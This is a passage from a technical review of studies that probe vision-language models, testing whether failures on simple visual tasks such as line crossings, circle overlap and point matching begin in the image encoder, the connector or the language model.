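### Near-perfect probes and poor answers

The table shows the accuracy of the probes and of the models themselves, in per cent:

| Model | Task | Probe before connector | Probe after connector | Model's own answers |
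|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | Line crossings | 99.47 | 99.58 | 33.14 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | Two circles | 99.82 | 99.73 | 73.21 |
| Phi-3.5 | Line crossings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 37.78 |
| Phi-3.5 | Two circles | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.63 |

Given the size of the test sets, the percentages for the LLaVA-OneVision probes correspond to only five errors on lines before the connector and four after it, and two errors on circles before the connector and three after it. The probes on Phi-3.5 made no errors.

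LLaVA-OneVision itself scores at chance on lines. Its 73.21% on circles is only about eight points better than always answering "No". The models' scores come from the original BlindTest images and the probes' scores from the newly generated ones, so they are not strictly comparable, but the different images can hardly explain a gap of more than 60 points on lines.

The study is inconsistent about which encoder belongs to which model. The caption of its results table pairs LLaVA-OneVision with CLIP and Phi-3.5 with SigLIP, while the workshop paper's description of the models reverses the pairs. The feature sizes show that the description is right. SigLIP produces 729 patches with 1,152 features each, as in LLaVA-OneVision, and the large CLIP encoder produces 576 patches with 1,024 features each, as in Phi-3.5. The perfect scores therefore belong to CLIP, but the encoders differ by at most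 five test images on either task, which is too few to show that CLIP is better.

These results count against the late-fusion explanation, at least as the team first stated it. Both encoders processed the images without the question, yet their features contained enough information for a linear classifier to answer it. Late fusion could still cause failures in a different way, because an encoder that doesn't receive the question cannot make the relevant detail stand out for the language model.

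The connectors also don't seem to cause the failures on these two tasks. Even the one in Phi-3.5, which greatly reduces the number of vectors, did not lower the probe's accuracy.

### The case against the language model

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues conclude that the language models have access to the visual information they need but fail to decode it into correct answers. The best evidence is the probe after the connector, because it receives only the average of the connector output that the language model receives. Any information the probe can use is therefore also available to the language model.

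The team's other evidence comes from LLaVA-OneVision models of different sizes, which share the same type of encoder. The largest have much better average scores than the smallest, but the results on the two probed tasks are less clear. The "si" versions are trained on single images, and the "ov" versions also on multiple images and video. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Parameters | Lines, si | Lines, ov | Circles, si | Circles, ov |
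|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.14 | 17.28 | 73.21 | 75.07 |
| 7 billion | 44.50 | 48.17 | 84.67 | 83.93 |
| 72 billion | 45.33 | 45.83 | 83.48 | 90.92 |

Increasing model size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters improves accuracy on both tasks, though some of this gain may be unrelated to vision. The small "ov" model scores 17.28% on lines, about half of what guessing would give, which suggests many of its answers were unusable.

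Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters makes almost no difference on lines, and on circles it helps only one of the two versions. If the larger models' encoders are as good as the one the team probed, even the larger language models fail to use information that a linear classifier can read almost perfectly. This fits the conclusion that the problem lies after the encoder, but it also suggests that a stronger language model is not enough to fix it.

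The choice of models also favours the conclusion. The models are small mainly because their language models are small. LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B combines a full-sized encoder with a very small language model, and in such a combination one would most expect the language model to be the weak part.

### The advantage of a trained probe

The probes had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled examples, while the VLMs answered without any training on these tasks. A probe also has a fixed set of answers, and it can't misunderstand the question or answer in the wrong format.

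For the probe, the labels determine which combination of features matters and where to put the cutoff between "Yes" and "No". A VLM has to learn both from its general training.

GPT-4o's errors on circles show how much the cutoff can matter. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues report its accuracy at each spacing, averaged over the questions about touching and overlapping. From these figures one can work out how often it answered "Yes", if every answer was either "Yes" or "No":

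| Spacing (% of diameter) | Correct answer | GPT-4o answered "Yes" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 (overlap) | Yes | 97 |
| 5 | No | 82 |
| 15 | No | 49 |
| 30 | No | 21 |
| 50 | No | 4 |

GPT-4o's answers clearly depend on the gap, but they switch from mostly "Yes" to mostly "No" at a gap of about 15% of the diameter instead of at zero. The model may be using the wrong cutoff, which a classifier trained on labelled examples would learn to move. But an encoder that blurs small gaps could produce the same pattern, and the accuracies alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

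So "the language model fails to decode the information" fairly describes where the answer goes wrong in the two small models, but it doesn't explain why. The language model may be unable to extract this kind of detail from image vectors, or it may never have learned which features to use for questions about circles. In the second case, training on a few thousand examples should close most of the gap.

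### Fine-tuning Bunny

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tried such training on Bunny, using training sets with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers, but Bunny still scored no more than 36.8%. Before training, it had done even worse on the touching question (11.7%) than on the overlap question.

Only the smaller training sets, with 10,000 and 20,000 images, helped. Bunny fitted its training images almost perfectly, so the team concludes that it overfits, and that the task may have no simple solution or may require training on several tasks together.

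At first sight, this answers the objection that the VLMs lacked practice. Bunny had more labelled examples than the probes and still failed.

But 36.8% is suspiciously close to what a model would score by always answering "Yes", which is about 31% on the overlap question and 38% on the touching question. The trained Bunny did better on overlapping circles and poorly on circles that were far apart, even though those should be the easiest case. We would expect this pattern from a model that mostly answers "Yes".

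Overfitting also seems an unlikely explanation for this failure. BlindTest's circles differ only in spacing, diameter, orientation and image size. Tens of thousands of similar training images should cover these settings densely enough to include a close match for most test images, so even a model that had memorised its training images should do well. A difference between training and testing, for example in how the software prepared the images or worded the questions, seems more likely to me than an inability to learn the task.

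The team did not probe Bunny's encoder either, so even a sound training run would not have shown whether the failure came from the encoder or the language model. The next section describes experiments that train one component at a time, which are better suited to this question.

### From wide gaps to narrow ones

A probe can reach 100% accuracy on its test images without relying on the property it is meant to detect. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained their probes on one range of distances and tested them on another to see how well they generalized.

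Probes trained on circles that overlapped or were separated by 5% of the diameter scored 100% on circles with overlaps and gaps of 25%, in both models and both before and after the connector. Probes trained on the wide spacings, however, did worse on the narrow ones by at least 18% (apparently percentage points).

With lines, performance fell in both directions. In the example the team highlights, going from lines that were close together to lines that were far apart lowered performance by 24 points, and the reverse lowered it by 39.

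The team infers that training on hard cases gives a more robust classifier, and that the probes do not overfit. The perfect transfer from narrow to wide spacings shows that the probe hasn't just memorised the spacings in its training set. But the probes trained on wide spacings fail on narrow ones, which suggests that at least these probes don't use a general feature for "these circles overlap", since such a feature should work at both spacings.

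### A shortcut through colour

A probe could succeed by using a quantity that merely correlates with overlap, as in the following example, which is not from the study.

Take two circles with a diameter of 96 pixels. When they are apart, they cover about 14,476 pixels together. When they overlap, the shared region counts only once. For circles of radius r whose centres are a distance s apart, its area is

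A = 2r² arccos(s / 2r) − (s / 2) √(4r² − s²)

With r = 48, an overlap of 25% of the diameter puts the centres 72 pixels apart, and A is about 1,044 pixels. An overlap of 5% puts them 91.2 pixels apart, and A is about 96 pixels. The coloured area therefore shrinks by about 7% in the first case and 0.7% in the second.

BlindTest varies the diameter of its circles, and the largest cover about three times as many pixels as the smallest, so a difference of 7% or less is weak evidence of whether two circles overlap.

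However, BlindTest's two circles have different colours, which makes a better shortcut possible. If the program paints the blue circle over the magenta one, the blue circle stays complete and the magenta one loses the shared region. Since the two circles always have the same diameter, the blue area minus the magenta area equals the overlap area A, whatever that diameter is. This difference is zero when the circles are apart and positive when they overlap.

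A pooled linear probe is well suited to computing this difference because it needs only features that measure how much blue and how much magenta a patch contains, and none that represent a gap, an edge or the relation between two circles.

This shortcut would also produce the lopsided transfer. In an image 384 pixels wide, the shared region covers 341 to 1,044 pixels at 25% overlap, depending on the diameter, and 31 to 96 pixels at 5%. A probe trained on the wide spacings would put its cutoff between 0 and 341, perhaps around 170, and would then classify every 5% overlap as "apart". A probe trained on the narrow spacings would put its cutoff between 0 and 31 and get all the wide spacings right.

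This doesn't prove that the probes used colour. A probe relying only on this shortcut would drop to about 50% on narrow spacings, and the reported loss of "at least 18%" is too vague to show whether these probes fell that far. Features that respond to overlap itself could also transfer badly, because the outlines of two circles meet at a different angle when the overlap is deep. An easy way to settle the question would be to choose the circles' diameters independently, since the blue and magenta areas would then differ even without an overlap.

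A similar shortcut exists for lines that are far apart. Line heights have only 12 possible levels, so when two lines are nine or more levels apart on average, one usually runs near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. To cross, they have to swap places within half the width of the image, which makes them steep. Lines that do not cross stay fairly flat. A probe trained on such images could count steep segments instead of crossings. This shortcut fails for lines that are close together, because they can climb steeply side by side without crossing.

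If the probe relies on a shortcut of this kind, the information is technically decodable, but there is little reason to fault the language model for not using it. The rule "less magenta than blue" is useful only if you know that the circles are equal in size and which one is on top. A language model answering questions about all kinds of images has no reason to interpret a colour difference as an overlap.

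### Other tasks and other models

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues extend their conclusion to all of BlindTest, although they probed only two of its seven tasks. Those two are unusually well suited to a pooled probe because the evidence is local. A crossing of two lines is visible within one or a few patches, and averaging a feature that responds to crossings gives a value that grows with the number of crossings, wherever they are in the image.

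Other BlindTest tasks depend on location. To name a circled letter, a model has to match the oval's position to that of one letter among as many as 20. Averaging the patches removes most of this information, unless the encoder has already marked the letter as circled. The same goes for following a coloured path from one station to another. A successful probe on line crossings is therefore weak evidence about these tasks.

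These findings plausibly extend to larger models in the LLaVA-OneVision family, which use the same type of encoder, but extending them to commercial models is a guess. Outsiders cannot obtain the features of GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude, and the developers do not publish enough about their encoders to show whether they resemble CLIP or SigLIP. These models also tend to give different answers from one another about the same circles, so a single explanation may not cover all of them.

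## The same encoder with and without a language model: matching points, depth and style

The probes on LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5 were trained on thousands of labelled circles and lines, while the VLMs got no such training. Fu and colleagues avoid most of this imbalance by using a fixed rule, which needs no training, to compute the answer from the encoder's features on five of their six tasks. They then ask a VLM built on the same encoder the same questions, once with the image and once with a blank image.

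### Six tasks and a readout for each

Fu and colleagues used four VLMs from Prismatic, a family of open-weight models that pairs different encoders with the same language model, Vicuna v1.5. The four encoders are CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and one trained to classify ImageNet photographs. According to the study, only the connector was trained when the encoder and language model were joined, so each VLM contains exactly the encoder that the readout uses.

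Three of the point-matching tasks come from BLINK, a 2024 set of visual questions that people can answer at a glance. Each task is to choose which of four candidate points in one picture, A to D, matches a reference point in another. In low-level matching, both pictures show the same scene, in different light or from a different angle. In semantic correspondence, they show two objects of the same kind, so the left ear tip of one cat matches the left ear tip of another. In the object affordance task, the matching points are on parts with the same function, such as handles, and the objects may be of different kinds. The readout for all three tasks is the cosine-similarity comparison described earlier.

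The art style task, also from BLINK, asks which of two paintings shares the style of a third. Here the readout adapts a method for copying the style of one image onto another. Let F be a table of the encoder's features, with one row per feature and one column per patch. The readout computes

G = F Fᵀ, so that G_ij = Σₚ F_ip F_jp

Each entry of G measures how strongly two features occur together in the same patches. Summing over patches removes information about location and leaves mostly texture. The answer is the painting whose G is closer to the reference's.

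The 3D object awareness task uses three or four pictures. One shows a different object, and the rest show the same object from different angles. The encoder produces one summary vector per picture, and the readout selects the picture whose vector has the lowest average similarity to the others.

Depth is the exception, because no simple rule turns features into distances. The task is to judge which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera. Fu and colleagues trained a decoder network to predict the depth at every pixel from the features of four encoder layers, then compared the average depth in the two boxes. The decoder was trained on NYUv2, a separate collection of indoor scenes, and not on the test questions. But its training did include labelled examples of depth, and it is powerful enough to infer some of the depth itself. The high depth scores are therefore open to the same objection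 as those from other trained probes.

The five untrained readouts still have an advantage because a researcher chose a suitable rule for each task, while the VLM has to infer from the question what to compare. Art style and 3D object awareness are the fairer comparisons because they don't involve marked points, whose locations are given directly to the readout.

### With the image, without it, and without the language model

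Each cell below gives the accuracy of the readout, the VLM and the VLM with a blank image, in per cent:

| Task | Chance | DINOv2 | ImageNet | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25 | 81.9 / 17.0 / 25.1 | 71.9 / 28.7 / 24.3 | 53.2 / 18.1 / 24.5 | 63.2 / 24.6 / 24.0 |
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 53.6 / 22.5 / 29.8 | 42.8 / 30.4 / 31.6 | 38.4 / 29.7 / 29.8 | 39.1 / 30.4 / 31.5 |
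| Object affordance | 25 | 41.1 / 15.5 / 15.4 | 38.0 / 17.8 / 16.8 | 29.5 / 17.1 / 14.9 | 24.8 / 14.7 / 16.0 |
| Depth order | 50 | 88.7 / 65.3 / 59.7 | 87.0 / 64.0 / 59.3 | 85.2 / 62.3 / 61.8 | 84.0 / 66.3 / 61.2 |
| Art style | 50 | 67.5 / 53.0 / 44.6 | 74.4 / 53.0 / 44.0 | 76.1 / 53.8 / 43.9 | 74.4 / 42.7 / 42.8 |
| 3D object awareness | 32.5 | 59.8 / 31.5 / 31.1 | 48.2 / 31.1 / 31.3 | 50.3 / 32.8 / 30.7 | 58.7 / 32.0 / 30.7 |

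The readout does better than the VLM in all 24 comparisons. The gap is widest on low-level matching, where it averages 45.5 points over the four encoders. The readout from DINOv2's features is right 81.9% of the time on this task, while the VLM built on DINOv2 is right 17.0% of the time, which is worse than the 25.1% it gets with a blank image. The average gap is 15.2 points on semantic correspondence and 17.1 on object affordance, where the readouts are not very good either. Both gaps are smaller than the 21.7 points on depth, which Fu and colleagues describe as the smallest.

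The gap still averages about 22 points on the two tasks without marked points, so the readouts' access to the marked locations can't be the whole explanation.

On object affordance, SigLIP scores 24.8%, which is at chance, and CLIP scores 29.5%, which is barely above it, although Fu and colleagues write that the encoders perform well above chance on all tasks. For these two encoders, the readout therefore gives no evidence that the VLM fails to use information from its encoder on that task.

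Replacing the images with blank ones lowers the VLMs' accuracy surprisingly little. On depth, they get about 60% right with blank images, perhaps because the question names the objects, so a model can guess whether, for example, a table or a bookcase is closer. The real images add between 0.5 and 5.6 points. On object affordance, the VLMs score around 16% with or without the image. This is below chance, which can happen when a model nearly always picks the same letter and that letter is right less often than the others.

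### Small test sets and a changed ranking

DINOv2 has the best readout on five of the six tasks, all except art style. Yet the VLM built on it is not the best on any task, and is the worst of the four on low-level matching and semantic correspondence. Earlier comparisons of whole VLMs suggested that encoders trained with text, such as CLIP and SigLIP, are better. Fu and colleagues consider this conclusion premature, because the VLM scores may depend more on how well the language model uses an encoder's features than on how good the features are.

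The new ranking is mostly noise, because the VLMs perform at or near chance on five of the tasks. The test sets are also small. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) reports only 139 questions in the commonly used BLINK set for semantic correspondence. The readout and VLM scores are consistent with 138 questions on that task and 171 on low-level matching. With 138 questions, a score near 30% has a margin of error of almost 8 points either way. CLIP's 9-point gap on semantic correspondence might therefore be sampling error, but DINOv2's 65-point gap on low-level matching is far too large for that.

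The markers in the pictures add another source of noise. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, tested nine VLMs on relative depth and semantic correspondence with markers of different sizes, shapes, colours and label positions. The style of the marker changed accuracy by up to 21% on the same questions. The ranking of the models also changed between random sets of 100 questions drawn from a larger pool. These effects make small differences between VLMs hard to interpret, but they are too small to explain the gap on low-level matching.

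### What the VLM receives

The comparisons with and without a language model also differ in how the images were prepared. The Prismatic models accept one image, so Fu and colleagues joined each question's pictures into one and padded it to the required shape. For the readouts, they only resized the pictures. Two square pictures side by side in a 224-pixel square would each be 112 pixels wide and take up a quarter of the pixels. At that size, a VLM may have trouble reading the letters next to the dots. Part of the gap could therefore come from the image preparation rather than from the language model.

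Two results suggest this is not the main cause. First, the VLMs still do much worse than the readouts on the depth task, which uses a single picture. Second, Fu and colleagues also tested three VLMs that accept several images on 3D object awareness. LLaVA-NeXT scored 34.0%, Phi-3 32.0% and Qwen-VL 43.0%, or 45.2% when the prompt included one solved example. Only Qwen-VL is clearly above chance, and even its better score is below the 48.2% scored by the weakest of the four encoder readouts.

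Another concern is that, as the study describes the training of the Prismatic VLMs, only the connector adapted and the language model never learned to work with images. This makes the language model a likely weak point. Fu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model, and found the same kind of drop. They note one exception with InternVL. When its encoder's features couldn't easily solve a task, the VLM couldn't solve it either, so there was no drop to explain.

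### Features inside the language model

Fu and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap. One is that the connector or the language model damages the visual features. They applied their readouts to the image vectors after the connector and after successive layers of the language model, and the accuracy stayed about the same.

With DINOv2, accuracy on object affordance and art style fell sharply in the language model's last layer, while accuracy on low-level matching fell less. Fu and colleagues suspect that this layer loses visual detail in order to produce words. In the VLM with the ImageNet encoder, the readout for art style even improved in the later layers, but the model still answered only 53% of the questions correctly.

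These readouts use the vectors at the image positions. They show that the information is still available there near the end of the model, but not that any of it has reached the position where the model produces its answer.

### Tuned prompts

The wording of the question could also be at fault. To test this, Fu and colleagues placed one, five or ten extra vectors before the question and trained only these vectors, on 1,000 examples of the task. Training can give the vectors values that no word has, so it can in principle find a better instruction than a person could write.

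One trained prefix vector improved accuracy only slightly, and using up to ten added little more. Fu and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is not the bottleneck. This is better evidence than testing a few reworded questions would be, because the vectors were trained on the right answers. A longer prefix or more training might have helped more, but the gains had already levelled off.

### Training one component at a time

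Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had trained Bunny on circles but had not identified which component limited its performance. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, using 5,000 examples of each task. They trained 16.7 million parameters in each component, the size of the whole connector. In the larger components, they used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network.

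Fine-tuning the language model brought the largest gains on most tasks. In the matching tasks, it also increased the language model's attention to the reference point, the four candidates and their labels, most clearly in the fourth to sixth layers. Fine-tuning the encoder or connector did not consistently increase this attention.

The gains were smaller on 3D object awareness. Fu and colleagues suggest that recognising an object from different angles takes more abstract features than light fine-tuning can provide. They also note that the training pictures were computer renderings, while the test includes a broader range of objects and settings.

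The comparison of components is biased toward the language model, however. The connector converts each patch separately, so training can't teach it to compare two points. The encoder processes the image without the question, so it has no information about whether the task is to match points or judge style. Of the three, only the language model receives both the whole image and the question, so we would expect it to gain the most from training even if the original fault were partly elsewhere. The experiment shows that the language model can learn to use the existing features much better, but it doesn't quite show that the language model caused the failure.

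### The preference for certain letters

With and without the image, the VLMs chose the letters A to D with similar frequencies. Fu and colleagues call the resemblance uncanny and infer that the VLMs ignore the images and follow preferences of the language model. They measure how far a model's letter frequencies p are from those of the correct answers q by the total variation distance,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

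It is 0 when the frequencies agree. A value of 0.5 means the model would have to change its answer letter on at least half the questions to make them agree.

| Model | Semantic | Low-level | Depth | Affordance | Style | 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.337 | 0.494 | 0.043 | 0.521 | 0.259 | 0.386 |
| Blank image | 0.399 | 0.380 | 0.101 | 0.488 | 0.427 | 0.195 |
| Encoder fine-tuned | 0.393 | 0.500 | 0.146 | 0.593 | 0.474 | 0.161 |
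| Connector fine-tuned | 0.391 | 0.364 | 0.040 | 0.391 | 0.118 | 0.105 |
| Language model fine-tuned | 0.078 | 0.121 | 0.103 | 0.190 | 0.071 | 0.069 |

Fine-tuning the language model removes most of the letter preference on every task except depth, where there was hardly any. Fine-tuning the connector also reduces it on art style and 3D object awareness, by more than Fu and colleagues acknowledge. The distance doesn't measure accuracy, though, since a model that guessed at random with the right letter frequencies would score 0.

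The table also suggests that the VLMs do not ignore the images altogether. On 3D object awareness, the distance is 0.386 with the image and 0.195 without it. The two sets of answers must therefore differ by at least 0.191, so the image changed the chosen letter on at least 19% of the questions, though it did not improve the answers overall.

Fu and colleagues don't recommend training on each task as a remedy. They also don't claim that current encoders are good enough, because people still judge 3D shape better than the encoders do. Other researchers have found failures that do begin in the encoder.

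### Giving the model the readout as text

If the language model is the weak point, it should do better when given the visual comparison in words. In *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*, Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026) ran specialised vision programs on six tasks from BLINK or based on it, and gave VLMs the results as structured text. On a harder version of the depth task, with three to five points to compare, this raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 52.42% to 81.45%. When given a depth map as a picture, together with solved examples, GPT-5 Mini couldn't order the regions from near to far. Small open-weight VLMs scored 21 to 25 points higher with text than with the same kind of information in pictures.

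For semantic correspondence, the text lists a similarity score for each of the four candidates, so the model only has to pick the largest number. This is much like the readout that Fu and colleagues use. The result shows that VLMs can use such a comparison once another program has made it. It is weak evidence about their own encoders, because those encoders did not produce the features.

### Where newer models lose the match

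Some of these failures have since become less severe. None of the four Prismatic models scored above 28.7% on BLINK's low-level matching questions, but Zhang measured 66.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 43.6% for InternVL3.5-8B. On semantic correspondence, those two models scored only 36.7% and 30.9%.

Zhang used larger test sets to look for where the answer gets lost. One is built from HPatches, which contains pairs of pictures of the same scene, and another from SPair-71k, which contains pairs of different objects of the same kind. BLINK's low-level matching questions come from HPatches, and its semantic correspondence questions come from SPair-71k. A third set consists of drawn shapes, both squiggles and nameable outlines, and the right candidate is an exact copy of the reference.

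Zhang used separate questions to recalibrate each model's probabilities for the four letters, to correct for any bias toward certain letters. This changed accuracy on the photographs by at most 2.6 points in any of the six models tested. So this bias, which was strong in the older models, explains little of what these models get wrong.

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results in per cent were:

| Task | Model's answers | After recalibration | Probe at the answer position |
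|---|---|---|---|
| HPatches | 77.0 | 77.8 | 80.4 |
| SPair-71k | 43.8 | 46.0 | 43.3 |

On SPair-71k, the probe does no better than the model, so the position that produces the answer doesn't seem to contain a better answer. The image vectors do contain one, because a readout comparing the regions around the marked points was more accurate than the probe by 16.3 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B, 25.9 in InternVL3.5-8B and 14.3 in Gemma-3-12B. The readout is given the locations of the marked points, which the model has to find. But Qwen3-VL-8B does well on the HPatches questions, which use the same kind of markers, so finding them can't be that model's main difficulty.

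When the shapes to be matched are exact copies, the failure occurs later in the model. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 41% of the squiggles correctly, while the probe at the answer position reached 64%. Recalibration did not close the gap. Zhang then removed or amplified the part of the vector that the probe relies on, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The model had evidently compared the shapes, but its output didn't depend on the result in the form the probe could read. The gap was about the same for nameable shapes, which counts against the explanation in *VLMs Need Words* (2026) that such gaps arise mainly for things without names.

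### The attention heads that compare two images

The two images here go through the encoder separately, unlike the joined pictures in the Prismatic tests. Zhang confirmed for Qwen3-VL-8B that changing the first image does not change the encoder's output for the second. The comparison must therefore happen in the language model, through attention from the second image back to the first.

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which determine how much each position takes in from earlier ones. Zhang identified 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B that link a candidate to its match in the first image. Zhang then spread these heads' attention evenly over the first image without changing the total attention on that image. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell by 17.2 points on squiggles and 32.2 on HPatches. Doing the same to other heads lowered scores by at most 2.8 points.

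On SPair-71k, the loss was only 2.2 points, so the heads contribute little there. The heads also distinguish poorly between right and wrong candidates. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the right candidate directs 10.4 times as much attention to the reference as a wrong one does when the shapes are exact copies, 1.9 times as much on HPatches and 1.3 times on SPair-71k. This is partly because the reference is the only marked spot in the first image, so it attracts attention from wrong candidates too.

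### Retraining the comparison

Zhang tried to repair the comparison by training only the parts of these heads that determine where their attention goes, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, on 2,000 questions from SPair-71k. For comparison, the same training was applied to randomly chosen heads in the same layers, and to all layers with a similar number of parameters. Accuracies are in per cent:

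| Model | Trained part | SPair-71k | HPatches | BLINK semantic | BLINK low-level | Squiggles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 43.0 | 78.2 | 36.7 | 66.9 | 41.4 |
| | comparison heads | 71.2 | 93.4 | 54.9 | 80.2 | 55.1 |
| | random heads | 67.7 | 89.9 | 49.9 | 80.8 | 45.1 |
| | all layers | 79.2 | 95.3 | 65.5 | 89.9 | 40.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | none | 35.4 | 53.1 | 30.9 | 43.6 | 52.6 |
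| | comparison heads | 60.5 | 83.7 | 36.7 | 56.2 | 36.6 |
| | random heads | 58.4 | 82.9 | 36.9 | 62.2 | 47.4 |
| | all layers | 72.8 | 94.1 | 61.4 | 84.5 | 49.2 |

Training the comparison heads raised accuracy on SPair-71k by 28 and 25 points in the two models, with most of the gain coming within the first 500 questions. The improvement carried over to HPatches, which was not used in training. But training random heads helped nearly as much. The chosen heads had an advantage of 3.6 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 2.1 in InternVL3.5-8B, the latter below the 3-point criterion Zhang had set in advance. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training on the task rather than from finding the right heads.

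The models trained in all layers give better evidence that the heads matter. Zhang copied the comparison heads' attention patterns from these models into the untrained ones, and this alone recovered 21% to 51% of the improvement on SPair-71k. Copying the patterns of random heads recovered at most 7%. When Zhang restored the comparison heads' old attention patterns in the trained models, the models kept most of their gains, so they must also have learned other ways to make the comparison.

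The all-layer result also helps answer the question the circle probes left open, whether a language model can't extract the information or has never learned which features to use. Training on 2,000 examples raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on SPair-71k from 43.0% to 79.2% without changing the encoder. The encoder's features must already have contained enough information for the higher score, and the language model could learn to use it. This evidence comes from the VLM's own answers, so it doesn't depend on a separate probe.

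Training the comparison heads can lower accuracy elsewhere. In InternVL3.5-8B, it reduced accuracy on squiggles from 52.6% to 36.6% and on nameable shapes from 92.6% to 77.6%. Zhang did not test general abilities after the training, and the attention-head experiments cover only these two models.

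## Following visual information through the connector and the language model

Fu and colleagues found that visual features stayed usable through the connector and most of the language model. Three other studies from 2025 take measurements at successive stages and partly disagree. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues) finds that the connector preserves nearly everything the study's probes can read. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues) argues that the connector loses a good deal of visual information, and that this loss explains some wrong answers. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues) examines the vectors through which the language model passes on information about the image.

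### Object class, counting and arrangement at each stage

Chandhok and colleagues trained linear probes on the pooled output of the encoder, the connector and the language model. They compared the probes with the VLM's written answers to multiple-choice questions on four tasks:

- naming the main object, with 15 choices such as "dog" or "umbrella"
- telling apart 15 dog breeds or 15 bird species
- counting one to four objects
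- saying whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another

The pictures for counting and arrangement come from PaintSkills, a set of artificial scenes. Accuracies for three of the VLMs, each with about 7 billion parameters, are in per cent:

| Task (chance) | Model | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Output probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object class (7) | LLaVA-1.5 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
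| | LLaVA-NeXT | 98.6 | 98.2 | 94.2 | 95.9 |
| | InstructBLIP | 99.0 | 98.9 | 96.8 | 84.0 |
| Breed or species (7) | LLaVA-1.5 | 92.1 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| | LLaVA-NeXT | 90.2 | 86.1 | 30.0 | 24.5 |
| | InstructBLIP | 92.9 | 93.3 | 44.6 | 12.5 |
| Counting (25) | LLaVA-1.5 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| | LLaVA-NeXT | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| | InstructBLIP | 96.6 | 95.6 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Arrangement (25) | LLaVA-1.5 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
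| | LLaVA-NeXT | 49.8 | 49.8 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| | InstructBLIP | 50.4 | 57.0 | 27.7 | 26.8 |

For object class, breeds and counting, most of the drop in accuracy comes after the connector. Accuracy falls by 13 to 15 points on counting and by more than 60 on breeds and species between the connector probe and the written answer. The connector itself lowers the two LLaVA models' accuracy by about 4 points on breeds and species, and makes little difference elsewhere. When the team shuffled the labels, the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT's encoder and connector probes fell to about chance on breeds and counting.

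A larger language model identifies breeds better but doesn't close the gap with the encoder probe. LLaVA-NeXT names 31.0% of the dogs correctly with 7 billion parameters and 49.4% with 34 billion, while the probe stays near 91%. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds. Language models have learned about these breeds from text, so they would lack the link between a breed's name and its visual features.

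The study's results for CLIP alone support this explanation. CLIP has no language model and answers by choosing the text that best matches the image, for example "There are three cats". On counting, it gets 49.0% right this way, while a probe on its image features gets 93.5%, a larger gap than LLaVA's. A trained probe can therefore have a large advantage even when no language model is involved.

The output probe is less informative than the other two. Its scores are close to those of the written answers in both LLaVA models, and the two match exactly on counting in all three VLMs. The vectors at the end of a language model mostly determine the next word, so a probe on them largely recovers the word the model was going to write. A low score there does not show that the language model has destroyed the information, which may still be available at the image positions, where Fu and colleagues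 found it. InstructBLIP is an exception on object class, where its output probe scores 13 points higher than its written answers. Apparently, the model sometimes writes the wrong answer even though the right one can be recovered from its output vectors.

### Why the arrangement probes score 50%

On arrangement, however, LLaVA-1.5's written answers beat the probes. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses information about how objects are arranged and that the language model partly makes up for it. They note that only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, a collection used to train open versions of CLIP, describe arrangement, compared with about 35% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data.

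But the language model gets all its information about the picture from the encoder. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answers 74.0% of the arrangement questions correctly. Vicuna, the language model inside it, scores 25.6% without the picture, so guessing doesn't explain LLaVA-1.5's score. The encoder's patch vectors must therefore contain much more about arrangement than the probe can recover from their average.

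The probe may also have been unable to find the right answer because it receives the picture without the question. If a dog is to the left of a cat, the answer is "left" when the question is about the dog and "right" when it is about the cat. From the picture alone, a probe can at best tell whether the animals are side by side or one above the other, which leaves two possible answers and an accuracy of 50%. The encoder probes for all the models score between 47.0% and 50.5%. The only connector clearly above 50% is InstructBLIP's, at 57.0%, and it can take in the text of the question as well as the image. This explanation assumes that the dataset has no fixed rule for which object the question is about, which the study does not specify.

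*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* shows the effect of averaging more directly. One of its tasks is to tell which of a truck's indicator lights is on. Probes on the average of all patches score close to chance throughout the encoder. When the researchers average the left and right parts of the image separately, the score for trucks 5 metres away rises to about 85% in Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the middle of the language model, a probe can identify the side even without this separation. Scores for this probe, which also receives the vector at the last position, jump from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two layers. By then, the language model has computed the side from locations that the encoder preserved.

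### Neighbours and patches before and after the connector

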